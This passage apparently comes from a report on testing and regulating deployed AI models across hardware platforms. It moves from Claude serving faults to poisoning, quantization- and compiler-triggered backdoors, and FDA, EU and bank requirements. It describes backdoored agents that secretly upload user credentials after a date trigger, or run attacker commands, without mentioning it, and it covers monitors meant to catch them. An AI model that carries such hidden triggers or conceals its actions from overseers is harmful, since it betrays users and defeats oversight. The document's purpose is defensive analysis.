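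A second fault, on the TPU servers, sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google did not have this problem.

The compiler fault had a longer history. Claude calculated the probabilities of possible next words in a 16-bit format, but the TPU compiler moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could therefore identify different words as the most probable, and the most probable word sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also hidden the bug in the routine for finding probable words. The same test code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

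Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults, besides Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were noisy. The faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to have no common cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the change in load distribution.

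Noise in benchmark scores can hide such a fault. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions. Chance can move that score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and half of those answers become wrong, the score falls by less than half a point. If engineers run the benchmark on a separate test server, an error in the live routing won't affect the score.

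Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a pre-release check for unexpected characters. It changed how the model chooses words by switching to an exact search and moving some further operations to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. The company gives no figures for how small a fault the new evaluations can detect, so a customer can't tell whether these evaluations would have caught the routing error while it affected 0.8% of requests.

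### Three acceptance rules

A tester needs a rule for deciding whether two platforms are close enough. There are three common ones:

| Rule | The platform passes if | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | Every output matches exactly | Someone must reproduce a result, or two machines must stay in step | Rejects harmless differences, and different chips can seldom meet it |
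| Bounded numerical difference | Every output is within a set tolerance | People use the scores themselves, or an engineer is checking a conversion | Decisions near a cut-off can change, and small faults pass |
| Equal task performance | Accuracy or another measure of success differs by less than a set margin | Overall quality matters and individual outputs vary anyway | Many individual decisions can change |

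*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose results other people can verify. It identifies differences between GPU generations as one obstacle to reproducing results, and concludes that reproducibility requires a single chip architecture. This is practical for a company that controls its own servers, but not for one whose customers choose their own hardware.

Small differences between chips can corrupt compressed video. In some neural video formats, the sender and receiver must calculate the same probabilities, or the receiver can't decode the data. When Pärnamaa and colleagues compressed a video on an Apple chip with a leading format of this kind and decoded it on an Intel chip, the picture was completely corrupted. Their own format solves this problem by having the sender transmit the critical values, so the receiver doesn't have to calculate them. This meant giving up some compression.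 Their format needs about 52% less data than a common hardware encoder for the same measured quality, while the format that failed needs about 70% less when it stays on one platform.

Chen tried to obtain identical outputs from INT8 language models by allowing only scale factors that are powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding, so the order of the scaling steps no longer affects the result. The change increased the number of layers in which two routines on one GPU agreed exactly from 8 to all 196 in the smallest model. Each of three models also generated identical text with either routine for all eight test prompts. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed.

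Shin tried the same remedy with ResNet-50 on an Intel processor and a Raspberry Pi, but the number of photographs given the same label on both fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the scale factors. The coarser scales seem to have increased the differences between the routines. Chen's result still holds for the routines Chen tested, but a company can't assume it will apply to another pair of chips.

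A test that allows a bounded numerical difference can show that two outputs are close, but not that both routines are correct. Chen showed this by planting five kinds of rounding and scaling fault in an INT8 calculation. The test allowed outputs to differ by one step between neighbouring 16-bit numbers, the smallest tolerance that still permits legitimate differences. Four kinds of fault passed every check in every test. Chen could detect the fifth, cutting off digits instead of rounding them, only by using power-of-two scales and requiring identical outputs.

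The X-ray company may not need to find such faults, since an error of one step matters only if it changes a score or a flag. But small errors in many layers can add up, so the company should apply its tolerance to the final scores as well as to the individual layers.

**Equal task performance.** AlphaFold 3 is a good case for this rule. It starts from a random seed, produces five candidate structures and ranks them. When Pazienza switched from one generation of TPU to the next, the top-ranked candidate changed in 18.0% of 300 predictions. But the top candidate went from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, in less than 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% when the seed changed. A researcher who accepts the variation between seeds has little reason to reject the new chip, but should report which chip produced the result so others can interpret a discrepancy.

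A small test can miss a real difference in accuracy. Testers sometimes call two accuracies equal because they found no statistically significant difference, but that result alone does not show equality. In the invented case where each of the Jetson's two processors was right on 15 photographs that the other got wrong, the measured difference in accuracy is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. This supports a claim that the accuracies differ by less than 1.5 points, but not that they differ by less than 0.5.

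The X-ray company's claim combines minimum performance standards with a limit on lost flags, so that an average can't conceal many changed decisions. Requiring identical scores would be unnecessarily strict, because a change from 83.2 to 83.1 doesn't affect the X-ray's place in the queue.

### Computers that check each other

Some safety systems run the same task on two computers and compare the results to detect a fault in either one. Designers may choose different chips because identical ones can share a fault. Shin warns that using different chips conflicts with 8-bit integer (INT8) arithmetic, since two healthy chips with different integer routines can give different answers to the same input.

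If two computers in a car disagreed on 3.9% of camera images, as the Jetson's processors did on photographs, and the camera took 30 images a second, they would disagree about once a second on average. The disagreements would probably come in bursts, because successive images look alike. The car would be undrivable if it stopped at every disagreement, but it would get no protection from the second computer if it ignored them all.

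One solution is to run the same integer routine on both computers and require identical outputs. A mismatch then indicates a hardware fault or corrupted data, but a bug in the shared routine could cause the same error on both. To guard against such bugs, designers can use different routines and compare something less sensitive than individual labels, such as whether both computers detect an obstacle ahead in several successive images. They first have to measure how often fault-free computers disagree under that rule, and then check with planted faults that it still detects dangerous errors. Running the model in FP32 may also help if the chips are fast enough, but designers would have to confirm that the outputs agree on their own model and hardware.

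The system also needs a planned response for when two computers disagree, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. The car might slow down and stop safely, or use a third computer to decide. Shin's experiments compared separate devices, and a study of a complete vehicle platform with several computing modules was still to come.

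## Tampering through data, suppliers and model conversion

Comparing platforms on ordinary inputs can reveal accidental differences, but an attacker can plant behaviour that those inputs never trigger. The earlier X-ray classifier, which misses every pneumothorax when a small white square appears in the corner, would have a backdoor if someone had caused this deliberately. An attacker could do so long before the system runs, by tampering with the training data, the model file or the tools that convert the model.

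### Poisoned training data

If the X-ray company buys images from several hospitals and pays contractors to label them, an insider at any of these organisations could poison the training data by adding mislabelled X-rays. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images for about $60.

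Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

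The figure of 250 applies to producing gibberish, a simple behaviour, and is not a general threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned small agents (trained them further on a specific task) to secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it often did from about 1,000. The result again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

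Later training on clean data may not remove the poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison made up 0.1% of the first stage's text, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents. It linked an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing a company's name, to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The researchers ran each prompt containing the trigger 32 times on each model. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%.

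On a standard test without triggers, the poisoned models never produced the command and scored about as well as clean ones, so a buyer who relied on such a test would not have detected the poisoning.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis of published experiments, estimates that poisoning an image classifier takes roughly 200 to 400 images, whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million. If that holds for the X-ray classifier, limiting each hospital to 1% of the data would give little protection, because one hospital could still supply 1,000 of the 100,000 X-rays.

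### Models and files from other people

The company might start from a public model instead of training its own. A backdoor in such a model can sit in the weights or in the model's structure, for example as an extra branch of calculations that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes an experiment in which researchers reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor in the structure still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for one in the weights. The survey also cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

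Nobody knows how common working backdoors are. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Some were suspicious branches, but when Childress and colleagues wrote, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. Attackers have carried out other kinds of supply-chain attack. They have uploaded models containing ordinary malware to Hugging Face, and in 2022 they hijacked a component used by test releases of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models.

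### Backdoors that conversion switches on

Quantization rounds many different weights to the same value. If a converter keeps one decimal place, 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models that behave differently at full precision can turn into the same quantized model. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well until a user quantizes it.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, showed that conversion can trigger a backdoor in two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. In 16-bit form, neither model swapped any terms for friend and foe. After conversion to INT8, one swapped 56% of them and the other 83%. After conversion to 4 bits, they swapped 82% and 85%. In the last case, a standard score for translation quality fell only from 33.4 to 31.3. The messages were synthetic and followed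 templates, which may have made the attack easier than it would be on real traffic.

The attacker may have to guess which quantization method the user will choose. When Dardini and colleagues prepared one of the models for INT8, it swapped 84% of the terms in that format, but only 46% with one 4-bit method and 5% with two others. The attack also works with more complicated methods. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: A Practical Attack on GGUF Quantization*, made it work on three language models in nine variants of GGUF, a family of formats that people often use to run models on their own computers.

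Even a genuine compiler that works as designed can switch on a backdoor. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested six image classifiers with three widely used compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the tampered models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 96.6% to 100% of images. On images without the trigger, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so the models would probably have passed the platform comparison described earlier.

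The backdoor attack relies on the tiny rounding differences that arise when a compiler reorders calculations. An attacker can target a single platform. In one test, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of images with one combination of compiler and chip, but no better than chance with the other five combinations.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 unaltered models from among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. They searched for images on which a model's two leading labels were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could decide between them. For 31 models, they found a pattern that made the original and compiled versions disagree at least 80% of the time, even when random values filled the rest of the image. They call these patterns "natural triggers", but nobody planted them, so they are not evidence that the models contain backdoors. They also cover much more of the image than a typical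 planted trigger. The result shows that a model and its compiled version can agree on every ordinary test image and still disagree on images that an attacker searches for.

Backdoors that depend on the chip are more limited. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* reports success rates above 94% for nearly all pairs of five Nvidia graphics processors, but only for a single image chosen in advance. The attack became ineffective with more than four such images in one model. Changing the batch size or number format didn't reliably stop the attack, but one step of further training on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working.

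The same remedy, further training, was less effective against the compiler attack. It reduced the attack's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24% on three models. Further training also produces a new version of the model, which the company would have to test again from the beginning.

### When detectors meet quantized models

Researchers usually evaluate backdoor detectors on full-precision models, although many products run quantized ones. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted a backdoor in two image classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for traffic signs. The trigger was a small white square in the corner. They then tried five detectors on each classifier in three formats:

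| Format | Successful detections, out of 10 | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 | 99.4–99.8% |
| INT8 | 0 | 99.4–99.8% |
| 4-bit (simulated) | 1 | 91.0–99.3% |

All three detections came from one detector, Neural Cleanse. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to every image. A label that needs an unusually small pattern is suspicious. On the full-precision object classifier, the attacker's label needed a pattern of size 216, compared with a median of 282. On the INT8 version, the size was exactly 27.9 for every label. These identical results suggest that the search had failed, much as gradient attacks fail when rounding hides the gradient.

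The study is small, covering one kind of backdoor in one network design, and four of the five detectors found nothing even at full precision. It shows that a detector can stop working after quantization, but not how often this happens. Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization. This makes sense for an ordinary backdoor but can miss one that becomes active only after conversion, so the company needs scans at both stages.

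### Does compression itself weaken a model?

Honest compression could also change how well a model resists altered inputs. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested this on classifiers that read brain signals (EEG) to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. They used recordings from nine people and trained each model three times. For one of their two networks, EEGNet, they compared these versions under a gradient attack of fixed size:

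| Version of EEGNet | Accuracy on unaltered signals | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| Half the weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| INT8, converted after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| INT8, with further training to suit the format | 57.5% | 22.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the attack made every version useless. The second network resisted better, with about 42% accuracy under attack, but compression again made hardly any difference. These tests used simulated INT8. On a real Jetson board, the converted models' predictions matched the simulation in 95% to 98% of cases.

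Attacks prepared on the FP32 version of EEGNet reduced the simulated INT8 version's accuracy by over 99% as much as attacks prepared directly on the INT8 version. They transferred somewhat less well to the version with half its weights removed. The INT8 result supports the X-ray company's plan to search for altered images on the FP32 model and then try them on the scanner.

Compression did reduce robustness to noise and poor image quality in another study. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, converted the weights of image classifiers to 4 bits. One model's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean photographs, but from 39.5% to 33.8% on photographs with severely altered contrast, which were among the worst cases they found. Their other main network, ResNet-50, lost almost no accuracy, but its file had shrunk by only 7%, so the conversion may have left most of it unchanged.

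The evidence doesn't show that compression consistently makes models safer or more fragile. Conversion left EEGNet's weakness almost unchanged, reduced another model's tolerance of poor images and switched on hidden behaviour in deliberately tampered models. Testers can't tell from the full-precision results which of these will happen, so they have to run the attack tests on the final converted model.

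### Working checks and their gaps

The X-ray company can combine six checks:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance: a record of who supplied and labelled each X-ray, and when | Data from unknown sources. It also shows which models to retrain if a supplier proves dishonest | Poison from a trusted supplier or insider |
| Signed artefacts: a cryptographic signature on each dataset, model and converted file | Any change to a file after signing | Tampering before signing |
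| Inventory of components, with exact versions | Whether the product contains a component that others have found to be compromised | Tampering that nobody has discovered yet |
| Trusted build tools: verified converters and compilers on a protected computer | A converter or compiler that an attacker has altered | Models that turn harmful in genuine tools |
| Scans before and after conversion | Malware and familiar kinds of backdoor | New or well-hidden backdoors |
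| Comparison with a reference | Changes that appear on the tested inputs | Triggers missing from the test, and backdoors already in the reference |

Build tools need protection because they can corrupt an untampered model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which a compromised quantization tool manipulated how weights were rounded. A company can guard against this by having a second team convert the same source model on a separate computer and comparing the two files, which should be identical if the conversion is repeatable.

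Scanners can also raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no clean model for comparison. In a test, it flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones. Another scanner, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them at a different speed. After a correction, it no longer flagged those two and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

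Such detectors may also raise false alarms on models with harmless specialisations. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had tested them on clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A clean scan doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Childress and colleagues cite a mathematical result that some backdoored weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, even to someone with full access to the model.

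Comparing a converted model with the original works best when conversion changes behaviour without any special trigger. Running the 16-bit and quantized translation models on the same messages would have exposed the swapped terms if someone had checked those terms as well as the average quality. *ReQOR* (2026) goes further by using the full-precision model to guide repairs to its quantized copy. The repair relies on the full-precision model behaving well, so it wouldn't remove a backdoor already active in that model.

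The company should sign the scanner's INT8 file once it has passed its tests, and the scanner should load only that signed file. Otherwise, someone could replace the tested model on its way to the hospital.

### What a buyer can do without the weights or training data

A hospital that buys a finished product can't scan its weights or trace its training data, but it can ask the supplier for the component inventory, the origin of the data and any ready-made models, and the results of attack tests on the converted version. It can also ask for a signature linking those results to the delivered file. A cloud service delivers no file, so the contract can instead require the supplier to give notice of changes.

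The hospital can test the product as delivered, on its own device, and concentrate on the errors that would do the most harm. Nobody can try every possible trigger, but the hospital should vary circumstances that could act as one, such as dates, file names and image sources. The backdoor built by Pallakonda and colleagues acted on at least 99.6% of requests when the date was set to 2026, so a test with that date would have exposed it.

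If the product can take actions, the hospital should monitor them directly and not rely on the product's own account. In the researchers' main test, the backdoored agents never mentioned the secret upload. A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every upload among 10,007 commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, which would mean about 17 false alarms a day for an assistant that takes 1,000 legitimate actions daily. All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other kinds of theft. Limits on where the assistant can send data, like the mail-server rule described earlier, don't depend on recognising the attack.

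A monitor of this kind can't protect against a backdoored X-ray classifier, because the classifier outputs only a score. The hospital can have radiologists keep reading the unflagged X-rays and compare their findings with the classifier's flags. Several missed cases from the same scanner or week would justify an investigation, but a backdoor used against a single patient would look like an ordinary error.

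## Requirements for medical devices and banks

Medical regulators assess a product before it can be sold, so a company selling an X-ray classifier has to submit evidence about a specific version of it. Financial supervisors mostly assess the firm. They approve few individual models, chiefly those a bank uses to calculate its own capital requirements, and otherwise check on an ongoing basis whether the bank can manage the models it uses. A bank therefore has to be ready to show examiners how it tests and monitors its current models.

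Medical regulators also watch manufacturers after approval, so the contrast isn't absolute. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026), the inspection manual that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought into force on 2 February 2026 has a section on cybersecurity.

### The American submission

To sell triage software in the United States, a company normally files a 510(k), a submission showing that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. This comparison is a weak test of robustness. If nobody tested the older device on altered images, matching its performance is little evidence of how well the new one performs on them.

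Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds binding duties for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly enough to include a device with a USB port. The X-ray company would have to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
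- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release updates, as soon as possible if a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

Congress wrote these duties with ordinary software flaws in mind. An engineer can often patch a faulty login page within days, but a classifier that can be fooled by small changes to its input may need retraining and retesting. The bill of materials would show which version of PyTorch the company used, but the statute doesn't mention training data or model weights, where a backdoor is more likely to be.

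The FDA's cybersecurity guidance of 3 February 2026 sets out the evidence the agency expects and, according to FDA records, supersedes the version of 27 June 2025. The revision made only minor changes, mainly to match new quality management rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The guidance places cybersecurity within a manufacturer's whole quality system. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) includes purchasing in that system, so the manufacturer has to control its suppliers as well as its own code. The recommendations are non-binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026), but Blue Goat Cyber, a security firm, notes that reviewers use them to judge whether a submission satisfies section 524B.

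The recommended file starts with a threat model and a security risk assessment. Architecture diagrams show how data and updates move through the system, and one must cover attacks that could harm many patients at once. Testers then check the security controls, scan for known vulnerabilities, feed the software malformed inputs and try to break in. The company submits the testers' report, including details of who they were, how independent they were and how long they spent.

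A device can pass all these tests and still have a fragile model. Testers who send malformed inputs usually look for crashes, for example by corrupting the header of an image file. An X-ray with a few slightly altered pixels is still a valid file, so the classifier will process it and may return the wrong score. A penetration tester may take over the server without trying to fool the model.

### The FDA's draft on AI

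The FDA covers attacks on the model in a separate document, its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft covers any device with at least one AI function, from design to maintenance. The FDA has not finalised it. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, which means the agency intends to publish it if it has the resources.

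The FDA's draft names seven threats. Earlier sections describe four of them: data poisoning, evasion, model theft and data leakage. The other three are deliberate overfitting, in which an attacker makes a model depend too closely on its training examples; manipulated bias; and performance drift that an attacker causes by changing the data a device receives. The draft does not list prompt injection, which would matter for any device that reads free text.

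For these threats, the FDA expects the company to describe its controls against corrupted and leaked data, show how the AI parts fit into its security diagrams, and include those parts in its tests with malformed inputs and attempted break-ins. To cover ordinary variation, the company should also test on data kept separate from training and report results for different patient groups, hospitals and imaging equipment. The draft sets no pass mark for altered images, so the company would have to propose and defend one, such as the limit of 5% lost flags in its robustness claim.

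The FDA publishes only a summary of a 510(k), not the full security file. The published figures for the cleared pneumothorax tool mentioned earlier cover its accuracy on ordinary X-rays, not its resistance to attack. A manufacturer may have run attack tests that the summary leaves out, so a hospital that wants to know should ask the manufacturer for the test report under a confidentiality agreement.

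### Changing a cleared device

A manufacturer generally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes mentions switching compilers, replacing libraries and supporting a new hardware platform. None of these automatically requires a new submission, but the manufacturer has to work out what the change could do to the device and record its reasoning if it decides not to file.

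The X-ray company can use the platform tests described earlier to judge whether a change is minor. If it replaces the scanner's chip and finds no lost flags in 299 trials, it has some evidence for treating the change as minor. It can hardly do so if 4% of flags disappear.

The security risk of retraining a model is easy to underestimate. The cybersecurity guidance recommends more documentation for changes that may affect security, such as new connections or encryption. It lists an algorithm change that leaves the architecture and connections alone as an example of a change unlikely to affect security. This is reasonable for most edits to a formula, but retraining a model on poisoned data can add a backdoor without changing its architecture or connections.

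#### Planning changes in advance

A manufacturer that expects to update its model can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

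A plan has three parts. The X-ray company could use one to add scanners from other makers:

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the classifier with X-rays from two further makes of portable scanner, which the plan names. The intended use and cut-off score stay the same |
| Modification protocol | Record who supplied and labelled each new X-ray. Test on patients whose X-rays nobody used in training. For each make, find at least 90% of pneumothoraces and flag at most 15% of other X-rays. Repeat the platform comparison and the attack tests. If any test fails, keep the old version |
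| Impact assessment | The update helps hospitals with the new scanners, but could miss cases that the old version found, and a new data supplier could introduce poison. Explain how the protocol limits each risk |

The plan wouldn't allow the company to make the software detect a second disease or dismiss X-rays without a radiologist, because either would change the intended use. It also wouldn't cover a third make of scanner. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points to the guidance's flowchart and example scenarios for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

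The company itself added the attack tests in the second row. Without them, it could follow the plan exactly and release a version that is as accurate as the old one but easier to fool.

The pass marks also need an absolute minimum. If the plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point, five updates could all pass and still reduce the share of pneumothoraces found from 94% to 89%. The company should compare each version with the one the FDA reviewed.

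### The European route

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already applies to the classifier. Software that informs diagnosis is generally in a risk class that requires a notified body, rather than a public agency like the FDA, to assess it before sale.

The regulation contains little about AI, but its requirements for platforms are unusually clear. Software must perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use. The manufacturer must state the minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security, including protection against unauthorised access. Annex II requires the evidence of software testing to cover all the hardware configurations and operating systems that the manufacturer lists. If the X-ray company lists both the hospital's graphics processor and the scanner's chip, it must provide test results for both. This requirement is more direct than any in Article 15 of the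 AI Act.

The regulation is weaker on manipulation. It requires developers to follow the state of the art in information security, and an assessor could argue that this now includes protecting models against attack. The AI Act explicitly names poisoning and adversarial examples, so assessors don't need to make that argument.

Once the AI Act's requirements apply to medical devices, in August 2028, the company will have to meet both the Act and medical-device law, but it won't need separate approvals. It can combine the documentation in one technical file, and the notified body assesses the AI requirements as part of the medical-device procedure. The attack tests and the clinical evidence should cover the same version of the product. A file with attack results for version 2.1 and clinical results for version 2.3 would not properly support the claims about either attack resistance or clinical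 performance.

This arrangement may change before it takes effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where machinery now is. Matching requirements would then have to come through medical-device law. A company planning for 2028 will need the attack evidence either way to show that its security is state of the art.

In Europe, the notified body has to approve changes to a device it has certified if they could affect safety or performance. For systems that keep learning after release, the AI Act lets a provider define some changes in advance so that they don't count as substantial modifications. That resembles the American plan but doesn't by itself replace the approval that medical-device law requires.

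### Attacking a bank to test it

Suppose a bank buys a cloud-hosted model that scores each payment for fraud and blocks those above a cut-off. In the EU, the main security rules for this arrangement are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025.

Under DORA, a firm has to test the systems behind its critical or important functions every year. Authorities also select some firms, mostly large ones, for threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled attackers try to break into the firm's live systems. The selected firms normally do this at least every three years:

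1. A small control team within the bank chooses the critical functions to test, such as payments, and the authority approves the scope.
2. An outside intelligence company studies who would attack this bank and how. The bank selects at least three scenarios based on that work.
3. The testers attack the live systems for at least twelve weeks. The bank's defenders don't know that it is a test.
4. Attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.
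5. The authority confirms that the test followed the rules.

This is a much more realistic test than attacking a copy of a model, since it includes the staff, the suppliers and the alarms. But it may never reach the fraud model. If a stolen password gets the testers into the payment system, they have no reason to study how the model scores payments. Even if they fool the model, they will have shown that an attack is possible without measuring how often it works. The bank can direct the test at the model by including a scenario in which criminals with ordinary customer accounts try to get fraudulent payments past it and are not allowed to break into any server.

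DORA sets stricter requirements for outside suppliers than the medical device rules do. A bank's contracts for services that support critical functions must give the bank rights of access and audit, and require the supplier to take part in penetration tests. If a test could disrupt a cloud provider's other customers, several banks can arrange a joint test.

The bank also needs an exit plan for each of these services that lets it move to another supplier or bring the work in-house without interrupting its business. It has to test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It could test the plan by restoring its system on a second cloud and checking that payments go through. This shows that the service still works after the move, but not that the model makes the same decisions. If the bank scores 2 million payments a day and moving changes 0.1% of its decisions, 2,000 payments a day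 will have a different outcome. The bank should add the case-by-case comparison described earlier to its exit test.

A tested exit from a supplier is harder to achieve for a hosted language model. The bank usually can't take the model with it, so it has to switch to a different one and repeat the attack tests.

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Article 15's requirements for robustness and cybersecurity therefore apply to credit models but not to fraud models, which criminals have the most obvious reason to attack.

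### Model validation in the United States

American regulators have long treated faulty models like any other financial risk. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

It divides validation into conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, alongside continued monitoring. For the fraud model, the bank would first examine the design, assumptions and choice of training data. It would then compare the scores with the record of which payments turned out to be fraudulent. After release, it would check whether performance holds up as customers, products and markets change. The people who challenge the model need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed.

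The guidance doesn't mention deliberate attacks on models, and comparing scores with outcomes is a slow way to detect them. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments a month and the model catches 800. A new gang then finds a pattern that the model always misses and uses it to make 50 more payments a month. The share caught falls from 80% to 76.2%, which could look like ordinary fluctuation, and the bank only learns which payments were fraudulent when customers complain. Testing the model against attacks before release might have revealed the pattern before the gang found it.

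A bank can still include such a test under this framework, because validation is supposed to identify a model's limitations. The guidance also recommends looking at risk across models, including their reliance on common data. If a bank's fraud and credit models both use one supplier's customer records, poisoned records could damage both models.

When a bank buys a model, the agencies expect it to understand the model's design, development data and performance as far as it can, and to monitor the results itself, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The guidance links the timing of validation to how often and how extensively a model changes, so a bank could reasonably treat a move to another cloud as a reason to validate again, although the guidance has no section on replacing a supplier.

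The document sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it, although examiners can still act if poor model management is unsafe or breaks the law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of both.

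Bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, without waiting for a new rule, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. The OCC's framework for federal examiners (2026) covers agents too, under the government's term "Super Intelligence". It has separate parts on cybersecurity, testing, suppliers and operational resilience, and the uses it covers include fraud detection, payments and credit decisions. For an American bank with a customer-service agent, this framework is a better guide to an examiner's questions than SR 26-2.

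### Canada and Singapore

Canada has kept AI within its general model rules. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk. Its definition of a model includes AI and doesn't exclude generative systems.

It covers platforms more thoroughly than the American guidance. Before release, tests should show that the model works as expected in the production environment, meaning the bank's real systems and not just the developer's. A change to "supporting operational components" should prompt an independent review, as a change to the algorithm would. Monitoring should cover external dependencies such as version updates. A bank that cannot detect a cloud provider's unannounced upgrades would struggle to meet these expectations.

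OSFI also expects a contingency plan in case a model fails, deteriorates or becomes unavailable. A bank should keep a retired model for a time, as a benchmark or a fallback. The bank could then keep screening payments if the new model's supplier withdrew it, provided the old model runs somewhere else.

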